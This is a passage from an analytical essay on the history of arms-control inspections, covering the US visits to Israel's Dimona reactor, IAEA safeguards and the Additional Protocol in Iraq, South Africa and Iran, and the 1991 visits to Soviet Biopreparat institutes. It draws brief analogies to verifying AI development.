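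The separation plant was underground and six storeys deep. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) explains that Saint-Gobain supplied it under a separate contract from the official agreement between the French and Israeli governments. Public knowledge of the plant comes mainly from people who spoke years afterwards. Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described it to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Francis Perrin, who had headed France's atomic energy commission, then confirmed that France and Israel had intended the complex for weapons from the start. The dates in the table's last column come largely from French accounts, which put completion around 1965 and the first plutonium in late 1965 or 1966. On the eve of the June 1967 war, Israel assembled two or three devices elsewhere in the country around plutonium cores from Dimona.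 They became known in 2017, when a participant's testimony was published posthumously.

The record shows that Israel hid the plant deliberately. In September 1963, weeks after agreeing to regular visits, Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues that he feared the visiting Americans would discover it. The Americans' reports document the refusals, the missing buildings and Pratt's story, first told in 1961, that Dimona was a step towards nuclear power.

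The evidence that Israel staged what visitors saw is weaker. Cohen and Burr write that Dimona's staff spent weeks before each visit camouflaging parts of the site, so that visitors would form a credible but false picture of the reactor and its use. The notice Israel demanded gave the staff time to do this, but the American reports can't confirm it because the visitors saw only the result. The best-known detail, a fake control room showing false readings, comes from *The Samson Option*, a 1991 book by the journalist Seymour Hersh, who cited anonymous Israelis. This detail is plausible, but the case for deception doesn't depend on it. Cohen and Burr say that Israel was reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months. If so, the 1966 figures showing an idle reactor were false, whether the staff produced them with false dials or false logbooks.

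### Why the visits failed

The restrictions are the obvious explanation. Cohen and Burr think Kennedy's terms would have given the Americans "a fighting chance", but that depends partly on the year. If Israel began separating plutonium around 1966, smears taken in January 1965 would have come back clean, and only a search of the buildings could have found the plant. By April 1967 sampling might well have worked. Traces in the research laboratories would have proved little, because Israel openly held 150 grams of French plutonium there, but traces anywhere else would have needed explaining.

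More time at the site would not have helped the Americans, because they were looking for the wrong thing. In October 1964 the State Department, the CIA and the AEC jointly assessed how much Israel could do between visits. They assumed that no separation plant existed, that building one would require a new political decision, and that construction would then take about two years. If those assumptions had been right, one visit a year would have been enough to catch the work in progress, but annual visits were no use against a plant that was already nearly complete.

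The assumption also affected how the scientists interpreted their other evidence. The 1966 team saw no tanks holding highly radioactive waste and no laboratory able to support a separation plant, and took their absence as further evidence that no plant existed. But the team saw all this on one tour run by the same hosts, and a host able to hide the plant could also hide the tanks and laboratory. The team even counted the presence of French technicians during 1965 as evidence against cheating, although a French company had supplied the hidden plant. Members who returned grew more confident with each visit, although Israel was getting closer to a bomb.

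The uranium count had a similar flaw because it covered only declared material. The 1966 team's figures matched the records to within about 20 kilograms, but everyone at Dimona claimed to know nothing about the 80 to 100 tonnes of concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina. The team pointed out that Israel could run the Argentine uranium through the reactor between visits, and inspectors would not notice as long as the reactor appeared to be mostly idle. Checking that declarations are complete is now a central concern of nuclear inspection, under rules that did not apply to the Dimona visits.

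Political convenience also weakened the inspections. At a briefing before the 1965 visit, the State Department told the scientists that evidence of peaceful purposes could be used to reassure Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, and so help prevent an arms race. Nothing in the declassified team reports suggests that officials told the scientists what to conclude. American guidance published by the National Security Archive told team members to say, if asked, that they were prepared to visit any installations the Israeli government considered appropriate.

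Officials also treated reassuring results as stronger evidence than they were. After the 40-minute tour of 1962, a senior CIA official complained that "certain basic intelligence requirements" remained unmet, but within weeks American diplomats were telling Nasser that the visit had confirmed Israel's account. In February 1965 the State Department still worried that Israel might have concealed a decision to build weapons, but it was willing to let Eshkol put off the next visit until after his November election, partly because the team had found nothing. The next visit came fourteen months after the last, and by the French accounts Israel finished the plant in between.

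Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both wanted to stop Israel from building a bomb while keeping good relations with it. If inspectors had admitted that they could not tell whether Israel was building one, the presidents would have had to choose between those goals. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had in effect given that answer before the regular visits began. In early 1963, AEC official Algie Wells pointed out that visitors without the power to audit nuclear material "would not provide assurance" that Israel was not using the material for military purposes.

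### The people who doubted

Some Americans were never persuaded. In 1961, months after the first visit, intelligence analysts wrote that Israel "may have decided to undertake a nuclear weapons program", and estimated that it could make one or two crude weapons a year by 1965–66 if it had a large enough separation plant. In 1963 James Spain, a State Department planner, raised the "disquieting thought" that perhaps there was nothing at Dimona and Israel would one day produce a weapon developed somewhere else. He was wrong about the place, but he had seen that a clean report on one site could not rule out weapons work at another.

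Robert Webber, a physicist and the embassy's science attaché, was the most persistent doubter. He told colleagues that the AEC's visitors were badly mistaken to discount Dimona's military potential, and he suspected hidden work on plutonium somewhere. He had come to this view gradually, since early in 1963 he still assumed that Israel was making no serious effort to build a bomb.

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was in Israel at the same time as the 1965 team and stayed in the same hotel for one night. When an Israeli caller warned Talmi of this, Talmi seemed relieved to learn that none of the Americans knew Kissinger personally. Two days after the team toured Dimona, Kissinger, who had been talking to Israeli leaders and scientists, told diplomats at the embassy that he believed Israel had already embarked on building nuclear weapons. Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister,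 had struck him as the strongest advocate of a nuclear deterrent. According to Cohen (2020), in *Duplicity and Self-Deception*, Kissinger said the scientists were sure that Israel needed such weapons and "knew how to make them".

Nobody knows exactly how Kissinger reached his conclusion, and it is easy to overrate a confident guess that turns out right. Other officials with much the same facts thought the programme might be a bluff to frighten the Arabs or a weapons project that American pressure had derailed. But those who doubted Israel's assurances relied mostly on evidence that the guides at Dimona did not control. Israel had secretly bought uranium and ordered a ballistic missile from the French company Dassault. The missile could carry a nuclear warhead, which suggested that Israel had nuclear plans.

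The last and best lead came in February 1967, when several Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished a separation plant at Dimona or was about to, that the reactor had been running at full capacity, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, doubted the last claim. His bureau thought some of the others plausible, though it could not prove them, and he urged the next team to investigate them. It is unknown whether the scientists who went in April saw his memo. They asked about Saint-Gobain, accepted the denial, and reported that there was no separation plant. Israel assembled its first devices about a month later. The visits went on until 1969, when President Nixon ended them and reached an understanding with Golda Meir, Eshkol's successor, that the United States would tolerate Israel's weapons as long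 as Israel kept them secret.

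## How do nuclear inspectors conclude that a country hides nothing?

The Americans who toured Dimona had no right to take measurements or open doors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have both rights, within limits, in almost every country that has joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to build nuclear weapons and agree to let the agency check their nuclear material under a system called safeguards. Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly checked one declared facility at a time, and a country whose facilities all passed was generally assumed to be hiding nothing. Iraq, a treaty member, showed that this assumption was unreliable.

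### Iraq before 1991

In late November 1990, while a coalition assembled forces to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq and accounted for all the material under safeguards. A British minister reported the result to Parliament a week later, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard 1990).

Safeguards inspectors work like auditors. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and the inspectors count the items, measure some of them, and fit seals and cameras that should reveal any movement before the next visit. This method detects whether any of the reported material is missing. Iraq's reported material was all in place, but Iraq also had uranium it had not reported.

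Iraq did much of its hidden work at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, which inspectors visited regularly. Demetrius Perricos led the first IAEA team there after the war. He recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, that escorts had taken earlier inspectors to only two or three facilities. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that those inspectors knew of two reactors, a small store and a small fabrication plant. Iraq did most of its clandestine development in a newer area of the site that no safeguards inspector had entered, so the regular visits covered almost none of the hidden work.

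The International Atomic Energy Agency may demand a "special inspection" beyond the places a state has declared. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, counts only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection amounts to accusing a sovereign state, and the agency prefers quieter visits that both sides can call voluntary.

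Even the declared material was less safe than the November report suggested. According to the IAEA, Iraq disclosed in 1995 that it had planned to recover highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and convert it into metal by April 1991. Coalition air raids stopped the work in January 1991. The inspectors had confirmed that the material was there while Iraq was preparing to take it.

### What inspectors found after the war

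In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered the defeated Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear weapons work, and gave inspectors far wider powers than any safeguards agreement does. Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and one plant that made uranium concentrate. According to a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq left out its enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing the weapon itself.

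The first team, of about 35 people, also went to Tarmiya, an industrial complex with a very large electricity supply. They returned with photographs, believing it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose. A veteran of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, then sorted the photographs into two piles in the agency's Vienna offices. He explained that Iraq had meant to enrich uranium to about 5% in the larger halls and to higher levels in the smaller ones, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge.

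Iraq was using electromagnetic isotope separation. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The method sends charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had abandoned it for uranium soon after the Second World War because it used so much electricity, and few inspectors expected to find it. At Tuwaitha the team saw huge magnets, which the Iraqis explained as equipment for physics experiments. The inspectors had reached the right places but had no one who could recognise the equipment there.

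Other leads came from national technical means, the tools a state uses to watch another from outside, such as satellites and signal interception. Images from member states led inspectors to an army barracks, where Iraqi officials obstructed them so seriously that the IAEA's director general went to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work but still did not admit that it was meant for a bomb. Until 1995 it also claimed to have developed centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, at Tuwaitha. It then admitted that it had done the work at Rashdiya, a Baghdad suburb, as the IAEA had long believed.

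Inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998. By then, they were confident that they had missed no significant component, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council in 2003, though the IAEA "did not claim absolute certainty". They had removed all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the country, according to the agency's January 2003 update, which the Acronym Institute reproduces. This took more than seven years and required the leverage that came from Iraq's defeat in war.

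### The Additional Protocol

No ordinary country would accept the terms that the Security Council imposed on Iraq, so the IAEA looked for weaker terms that most countries might sign. Its analysts also began to check whether everything they knew about a state was consistent, instead of assessing each facility separately. Some measures, such as environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited and the use of satellite images, needed no new powers. For the others, the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Each state decides whether to sign it.

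A state that signs the Additional Protocol must report its nuclear material, its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, the workshops that build centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may ask for access to these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. An inspector at Tuwaitha could have used the two-hour rule to see the rest of the site. The state may insist on managed access, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

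Under the protocol, inspectors need a reason, such as an inconsistency in the state's reports, to visit most places away from nuclear sites, and they may not systematically verify its declarations. They therefore cannot inspect a random sample of the country's buildings, which would let them calculate their chance of finding hidden activity, and their coverage depends on how good their leads are.

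Inspectors also take wipe samples, rubbing surfaces with cotton cloths and sending them to laboratories that can measure the isotopes in a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Plants that process uranium shed such particles, and a particle with 60% uranium-235 can only have come from enrichment, whatever the host says the building was for. In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had sanitised sites, yet inspectors still found traces of processed uranium more than fifteen years later. These traces were good evidence of past work, but inspectors found them too late to stop it.

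Inspectors' work involves many small checks. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals.

According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, Iraq could not have carried on most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had held the protocol's powers. That is plausible, but it is less certain that the protocol would have exposed the work at Tarmiya, where inspectors with even greater powers walked round the buildings and took them for a chemical plant. A state planning to cheat might also not have signed the protocol at all. The protocol has brought smaller secrets to light. In 2004, soon after its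 own protocol took effect, South Korea reported that some of its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in an undeclared experiment four years earlier.

### "All nuclear material"

For a state with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which it calls the broader conclusion. For other states it concludes at most that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". In the terms used earlier, the word "all" makes the broader conclusion a country claim rather than a set of site claims.

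The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) sets out what the agency needs before it concludes that a state is hiding nothing. It must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material or secretly produced or processed nuclear material at declared facilities, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" anywhere in the state. To decide on this last point, analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results, open sources and information from other governments, and they have to resolve every discrepancy. The agency acknowledges that without an additional protocol in force, it can't give credible assurance about undeclared material, even if it has seen nothing suspicious.

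| Agreements in force, 2024 | What the IAEA concluded | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material in peaceful use | 75 |
| Full agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material in peaceful use | 61 |
| Full agreement, no protocol | Declared material in peaceful use | 31 |
| Full agreement with outdated exemptions for states with little material | No conclusion | 15 |
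| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Those items in peaceful use | 3 |
| Voluntary agreement (the five recognised nuclear powers) | Material at selected facilities in peaceful use, or properly withdrawn | 5 |

These figures come from the IAEA's summary for 2024, when Morocco first received the broader conclusion. The latest count, for 2025, is still 75 states, with 63 under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). China and the United States are not among the 75. As nuclear powers, they let the agency check material only at selected facilities, so it has never tried to establish that either hides nothing.

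The broader conclusion covers one year and concerns nuclear material, so a team designing a warhead on computers would not contradict it. It also does not mean that a country lacks the capacity to build weapons. Japan has received it for years while owning tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for many weapons.

Whether "no indication" justifies "all" also depends on how likely the agency was to find an indication, and its annual statement gives no figure for that. No state with the broader conclusion is publicly known to have had a hidden weapons programme at the time, which is encouraging, but the states that sign a protocol and then satisfy years of questions are mostly states with nothing to hide. Western intelligence agencies knew about Libya's covert project, which it gave up in late 2003, before inspectors did. The agency thinks a building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was very likely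 a reactor, and inspectors were not the first to find that either. Neither country had a protocol in force, so these failures are little evidence of how well the protocol works.

After a favourable conclusion, the agency also makes fewer routine visits to a state's declared facilities, reasoning that the state is now unlikely to have an undeclared plant to process diverted material. This saves money, and the arrangement covered 70 states in 2023. If the agency were wrong about one of them, it would be making fewer visits to the country where it most needed to look.

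The agency can withdraw its assurance. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records that one state lost the broader conclusion that year. The agency has also been unable to draw it for Ukraine, because war conditions outside Kyiv's control keep inspectors from some declared material. Knowledge of this kind goes out of date quickly once inspectors leave. Since June 2025, inspectors have had no access to the declared Iranian facilities that were attacked that month, and a year later the IAEA (2026) reported that it had lost track of the material there.

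### South Africa

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. Because many governments suspected it had worked on a bomb, the IAEA's member states asked the director general to verify that its list of nuclear installations and material was complete. The IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992) was the first result of that request.

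South Africa did not tell the inspectors why it had so much highly enriched uranium, and the Belfer Center notes that its initial inventory did not mention weapons. President F. W. de Klerk did not tell parliament until March 1993 that the country had built a small nuclear arsenal and dismantled it before joining the treaty. Kelley puts the total at seven explosive devices. Engineers had melted down the uranium from the devices and returned it to storage, so the inspectors had counted it correctly for more than a year without official word that it had been in bombs.

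To check that none was missing, inspectors had to work out how much the enrichment plant could have made in its whole life. Enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235. It only moves it, so the amount that entered the plant has to equal the amount in the product plus the amount left in the waste:

U-235 in product = U-235 in feed − U-235 in waste

The product is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two large quantities. If the plant left 250 tonnes of waste and inspectors misjudge its uranium-235 content by a hundredth of a percentage point, the error is 25 kilograms. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb.

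South African authorities helped inspectors narrow the error. According to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, they opened disused plants and handed over old accounting and operating records. Inspectors could use these records to reconstruct how the plant had run. In September 1993, two years after the agreement, the IAEA reported that the amounts the plant could have produced were consistent with what South Africa had declared.

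The weapons themselves were harder to verify because the devices and most of the records about them were gone by the time the inspectors arrived, and the agency lacked the expertise to check how a country had built and dismantled weapons. A few specialists reconstructed the history on visits that South Africa arranged freely. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. South Africa kept an open invitation to return to any site of the old programme, but the agency did not draw the broader conclusion until around 2010, nearly two decades after it started.

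Much of the confidence in this case comes from the host's behaviour. The government had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, so it had every reason to produce records that matched the material. A less willing host could have had the same waste and measuring errors, and inspectors would have had no good way to tell an honest discrepancy from one hidden bomb.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

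Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. For nearly four years the IAEA had only satellite images and other outside information, and ElBaradei later said it could reach no conclusion about Iraq's compliance in that period. Inspectors did return briefly each January from 2000 to 2002 under the ordinary safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA (2002), those visits only verified the sealed uranium at Tuwaitha. They therefore gave no more assurance about the rest of Iraq than the November 1990 visit had.

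Full inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to comply. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) covers the sixteen weeks that followed. Teams averaging 14 people made 237 inspections at some 148 locations, 27 of them new, and entered more than 1,600 buildings. They gave no notice for the great majority of these visits. Iraq let them into every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes.

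Inspectors in Iraq also gathered evidence that did not depend on choosing the right building. They drove a vehicle with radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres. Samples from Iraq's main rivers, canals and lakes contained radioactive isotopes from hospitals, which Iraq was allowed to use, and this was some evidence that the survey could detect small releases. The inspectors copied 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and procurement offices to learn what Iraq had been buying. They counted and weighed the uranium under seal, and it matched the records. Fewer than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked for its successor company.

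Inspectors could test specific accusations too. The United States believed that Iraq had ordered high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. After examining documents and sites, the IAEA found nothing to contradict Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. Documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to the UN's published summary. However, the review was incomplete. In January ElBaradei had asked for "the next few months", as UN News reported in *IAEA chief* (2003), and the agency later said it had run out of time.

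American leaders were not persuaded. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes at the same meeting, after ElBaradei had rejected it (Democracy Now!, 2003). Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that the return of inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever". On 16 March 2003 he said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and pointed to the agency's history of underestimating Iraq. Inspectors withdrew two days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

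The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the occupied country with no government to obstruct it. It reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that there was no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The inspectors had been right about the programme, but they had missed parts and documents that had been buried for twelve years in the garden of a former head of the centrifuge project. He led Americans to them in June 2003.

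Cheney's argument for doubting the inspectors in March 2003 had some basis, because the agency had missed Iraq's earlier programme and had relied on Iraqi admissions for part of what it learned up to 1995. If an inspection with an 81% chance of detecting a hidden programme found nothing, someone who began 80% sure that one existed would still be 43% sure. But the failures before 1991 came from inspectors who saw three or four buildings by appointment, so they were a poor guide to what teams could find when they arrived unannounced with detectors and a right to enter everywhere.

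The failure of the specific accusations should also have counted for more than it did. When inspectors follow a tip and find nothing, they learn more than they would from searching a building picked at random, because a sound tip would have made them more likely to find a programme. The source of the tip also becomes less credible. The agency repeatedly asked governments for such leads and found those it received limited in number and quality. American officials kept their high estimate even as each piece of evidence behind it was discredited. At Dimona, officials had made the opposite mistake of treating weak evidence as strong. In both cases the error suited a policy they already preferred.

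Some officials would have had a better argument if they had talked about how much harm a nuclear-armed Iraq could do. A government that thinks a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein would be catastrophic may refuse to accept even a 5% chance of one, and it can take that position without claiming that inspectors had failed. But then no realistic inspection could have satisfied it. Kelley's experience supports this, since one lesson from the three countries is that others may refuse to accept a successful disarmament. Iraq also had its own reasons for seeming to have more than it did, which added to the doubt.

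### Why the method suits nuclear material

Inspectors reached sound conclusions in South Africa and in Iraq in 2003 partly because enriching uranium takes a lot of raw material. To make 90% enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste has to process about six tonnes of natural uranium. Someone must mine or buy that uranium, convert it into a form the plant can use, and put about six tonnes of waste somewhere. A state can hide any one of these steps, as Israel hid its purchase from Argentina, but to keep the program secret it has to hide all of them.

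The material also stays countable. Removing a kilogram leaves the store a kilogram short, and producing another takes more feed and more work. Inspectors can identify the material through sealed containers by its radioactivity, and can tell roughly how someone made it from the proportions of its isotopes. Dust from the process stays in a building even after the owner repaints the walls. Among the ingredients of an AI model, compute is the most similar to nuclear material, since inspectors can at least count chips, whereas copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place.

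## What can visitors learn inside a research laboratory?

Research on biological weapons leaves inspectors far less to count than uranium enrichment does. A microbiologist trying to make a bacterium resistant to antibiotics needs cultures, laboratory animals and a notebook, and can keep the result in a vial in a freezer. A factory can grow it in bulk later, and inspectors cannot discover the vial by checking accounts for missing material.

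The law makes an inspector's judgement harder still. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, allows research and lets laboratories hold dangerous germs, since vaccine makers need them. It bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory therefore has to work out why it is there. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that a British draft of the treaty would have banned research and provided for on-site checks. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

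### Biopreparat

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It wanted to use new genetic engineering methods to make germs that could resist drugs and vaccines. Much of this work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that presented itself as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines but was run by a general and funded from the military budget.

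The fullest inside account comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988, who fled to the United States in 1992. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) reports that the organisation had about forty facilities in fifteen cities. About a dozen did only weapons work, and many others combined it with civilian work. The civilian cover made the institutes harder to identify from outside and let them turn visitors away by saying that a room held commercial secrets. The armed forces had their own laboratories and weapons stocks, separate from Biopreparat.

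Western intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat, but many academics were sceptical. In October 1989 the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, spent a Saturday at a military medical institute in Leningrad that had never received foreigners. Lederberg (1989) judged its work comparable to that of the US Army's own medical research centres. He may well have been right about that institute, but Leningrad also had a Biopreparat institute, whose director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain later that month.

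Pasechnik described a secret network across the Soviet Union that worked on plague, smallpox and other diseases. Christopher Davis, then on Britain's defence intelligence staff, says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that analysts had already known "a lot of the bones" but lacked the detail. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show senior officials drafting the denials that followed. One line, meant for the foreign minister to use with his American counterpart, was "We have no biological weapons." President Mikhail Gorbachev nonetheless invited the two governments to see some of Biopreparat's institutes.

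### Four institutes in January 1991

Accounts differ on who chose the sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit described here, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the sites were ones Pasechnik knew well. Alibek remembers that the Soviet side picked institutes it could "sacrifice", after the defence ministry refused to open any military site. The two sides settled the list in long negotiations, so both accounts may be partly true. The negotiations also gave the hosts months to clean the buildings and rehearse cover stories.

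About fifteen visitors arrived in mid-January and had two days at each site. They could not film or take samples away. The hosts tried to use up the time with long speeches and heavy lunches, and Alibek says they told the bus driver not to hurry.

The visitors first went to an immunology institute at Lyubuchany, south of Moscow, that did mostly theoretical and defensive work. Its director talked for most of the first morning. They found little there, though Davis noticed guns on the guardroom wall.

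Scientists at Obolensk, also south of Moscow, worked on bacteria, including plague. The institute's director warned the visitors that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine. Alibek had ordered the site disinfected beforehand, and writes that the visitors could have walked through without protective clothing. The warning kept them out of the plague laboratory and some of the test chambers, where researchers expose animals to germs sprayed into the air.

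The visitors did get into one steel chamber, but the hosts said the light bulb had burnt out. When Davis took out a torch, a Soviet scientist grabbed it and they struggled until the hosts conceded torches were allowed. The light showed dents, which suggested someone had set off small explosive charges inside to spread germs. The scientist said workmen had made the dents by hammering a badly fitting door into place. According to Alibek, the scientist had forgotten the agreed answer, which was to admit the explosions and say they were for defence research.

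The third institute, Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia, specialised in viruses. The visitors saw fermenters, the tanks in which laboratories grow microbes, that Alibek thought were larger than any Western vaccine maker would use. A technician told them that the institute was working on smallpox, which only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, had permission to hold. Senior staff contradicted the technician. Davis's group then waited in a room for an hour or more while, he assumes, the hosts telephoned one another to agree on a reply. When the visitors asked to take swabs, Alibek offered to seek permission but warned that it might take a long time, and they gave up. He had feared they would bring equipment that could detect smallpox DNA, whose presence would have been very hard to explain away.

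At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts had removed most of the evidence, but a machine for grinding dried material into very fine powder was too heavy to move. Powder that fine stays in the air and reaches deep into the lungs. The deputy director said they used the machine to mill salt.

David Kelly writes that the visits confirmed what British and American intelligence had concluded but produced no "smoking gun". Biopreparat's managers gave their superiors a similar assessment and counted the outcome as a victory, because the visitors could be suspicious but could prove nothing.

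### How much depended on the defectors

Israel had controlled the American visits to Dimona in much the same way, but those visitors left reassured, while the 1991 team left more suspicious than before. The main difference is that Pasechnik had told the 1991 team what the rooms were for. The visitors did not need a defector to doubt the hammer story, but a team that arrived believing in Biopreparat's civilian purpose might have accepted the salt, the quarantine and the closed doors one at a time. David Kelly thinks such information is essential when a host gives no honest account of a site, because inspectors have nothing else to compare the host's explanations with.

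The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account at the sites he had described. The Spectator (1993) reported that Russia itself had told the United Nations in 1992 that weapons research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Alibek, who had hosted the visitors, confirmed after his own defection that the hosts had deceived them.

A defector is most reliable on what he saw himself. Alibek describes a meeting in 1988 about loading anthrax onto long-range missiles aimed at American cities, but Leitenberg, who co-wrote a long history of the programme, says he found no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such a warhead. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, and the military officers who did know have said nothing except to deny it.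 Alibek may have described the plan accurately without knowing whether anyone carried it out.

Human sources can also be planted to deceive. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, a double agent run by American agencies kept telling Moscow that it continued in secret. The White House learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the messages did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty. But the episode shows why an insider's account, whether from a weapons scientist or a whistleblower at an AI company, is most useful when it contains details that others can check.

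### The Soviet team in America

The Soviet Union had demanded visits in return. In December 1991 a team of thirteen, including Alibek, toured three sites that had once belonged to the American weapons programme and a fourth that made vaccines for the military. The Americans had rehearsed too. A deputy commander at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the programme's former centre, had half his managers play suspicious Soviet visitors while the other half practised "plausible answers". Fluent answers told the visitors little, because honest hosts also have good reason to prepare. Alibek at first distrusted the Americans because they answered so easily.

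At Fort Detrick, the Soviet visitors asked to see a round building that Soviet intelligence had identified from satellite photographs as a possible test chamber. It held a pile of grey powder. The Americans said it was road salt, and a Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, another officer stopped the bus and climbed a structure to check that it was a water tower. Alibek saw rusting doors, cracked insulation and a dusty notebook from 1973. He learned that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with about two thousand in the Soviet programme.

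Alibek told his superiors that the United States had no weapons programme. Visits to four sites could not have established this on their own, but he also reasoned that Soviet intelligence knew of no other suspect facilities, as he explains in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*. Leitenberg's later research supports him, since Soviet agencies apparently never found a US site where such a programme could have been running. Alibek's inference was reasonable, but it depended on how thoroughly those agencies had looked.

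The official verdict, however, was that the visits proved an American programme still existed. *Biohazard* reports that Biopreparat's head and a colleague claimed this in a summary they attached to the team's ten-page report. The Kremlin received it with a recommendation from the army's biological directorate to continue offensive research. Alibek also says a general had told his officers they would lose their jobs if they found nothing.

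Alibek is the only source here for the wording of that summary, and he had fallen out with the man he accuses of writing it. Other participants support the broad story. David Kelly recalls that the Soviet side accused the Americans of keeping a "mothballed" capability. Davis thinks some of the visitors were convinced by what they saw, but that hardliners persuaded the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that the United States could restart its programme within months, a claim Davis calls nonsense. These accounts describe a weaker accusation than the summary did, that America could resume weapons work, and old buildings are more easily mistaken for evidence of that.

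If the general's officers were going to report a programme whatever they saw, their report was not evidence about America. Anyone in Moscow who did not know about the threat could easily have mistaken it for what thirteen eyewitnesses had found. The people who wrote it also had a lot to lose, because the danger from America justified their budgets.

### The Trilateral Statement

Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and in April he banned offensive research. More defectors reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories, on terms the three governments had yet to negotiate.

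In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute, with American and British observers present. The observers asked the questions while the Russian academics mostly watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was happening, and the observers left frustrated by how superficial the investigation had been.

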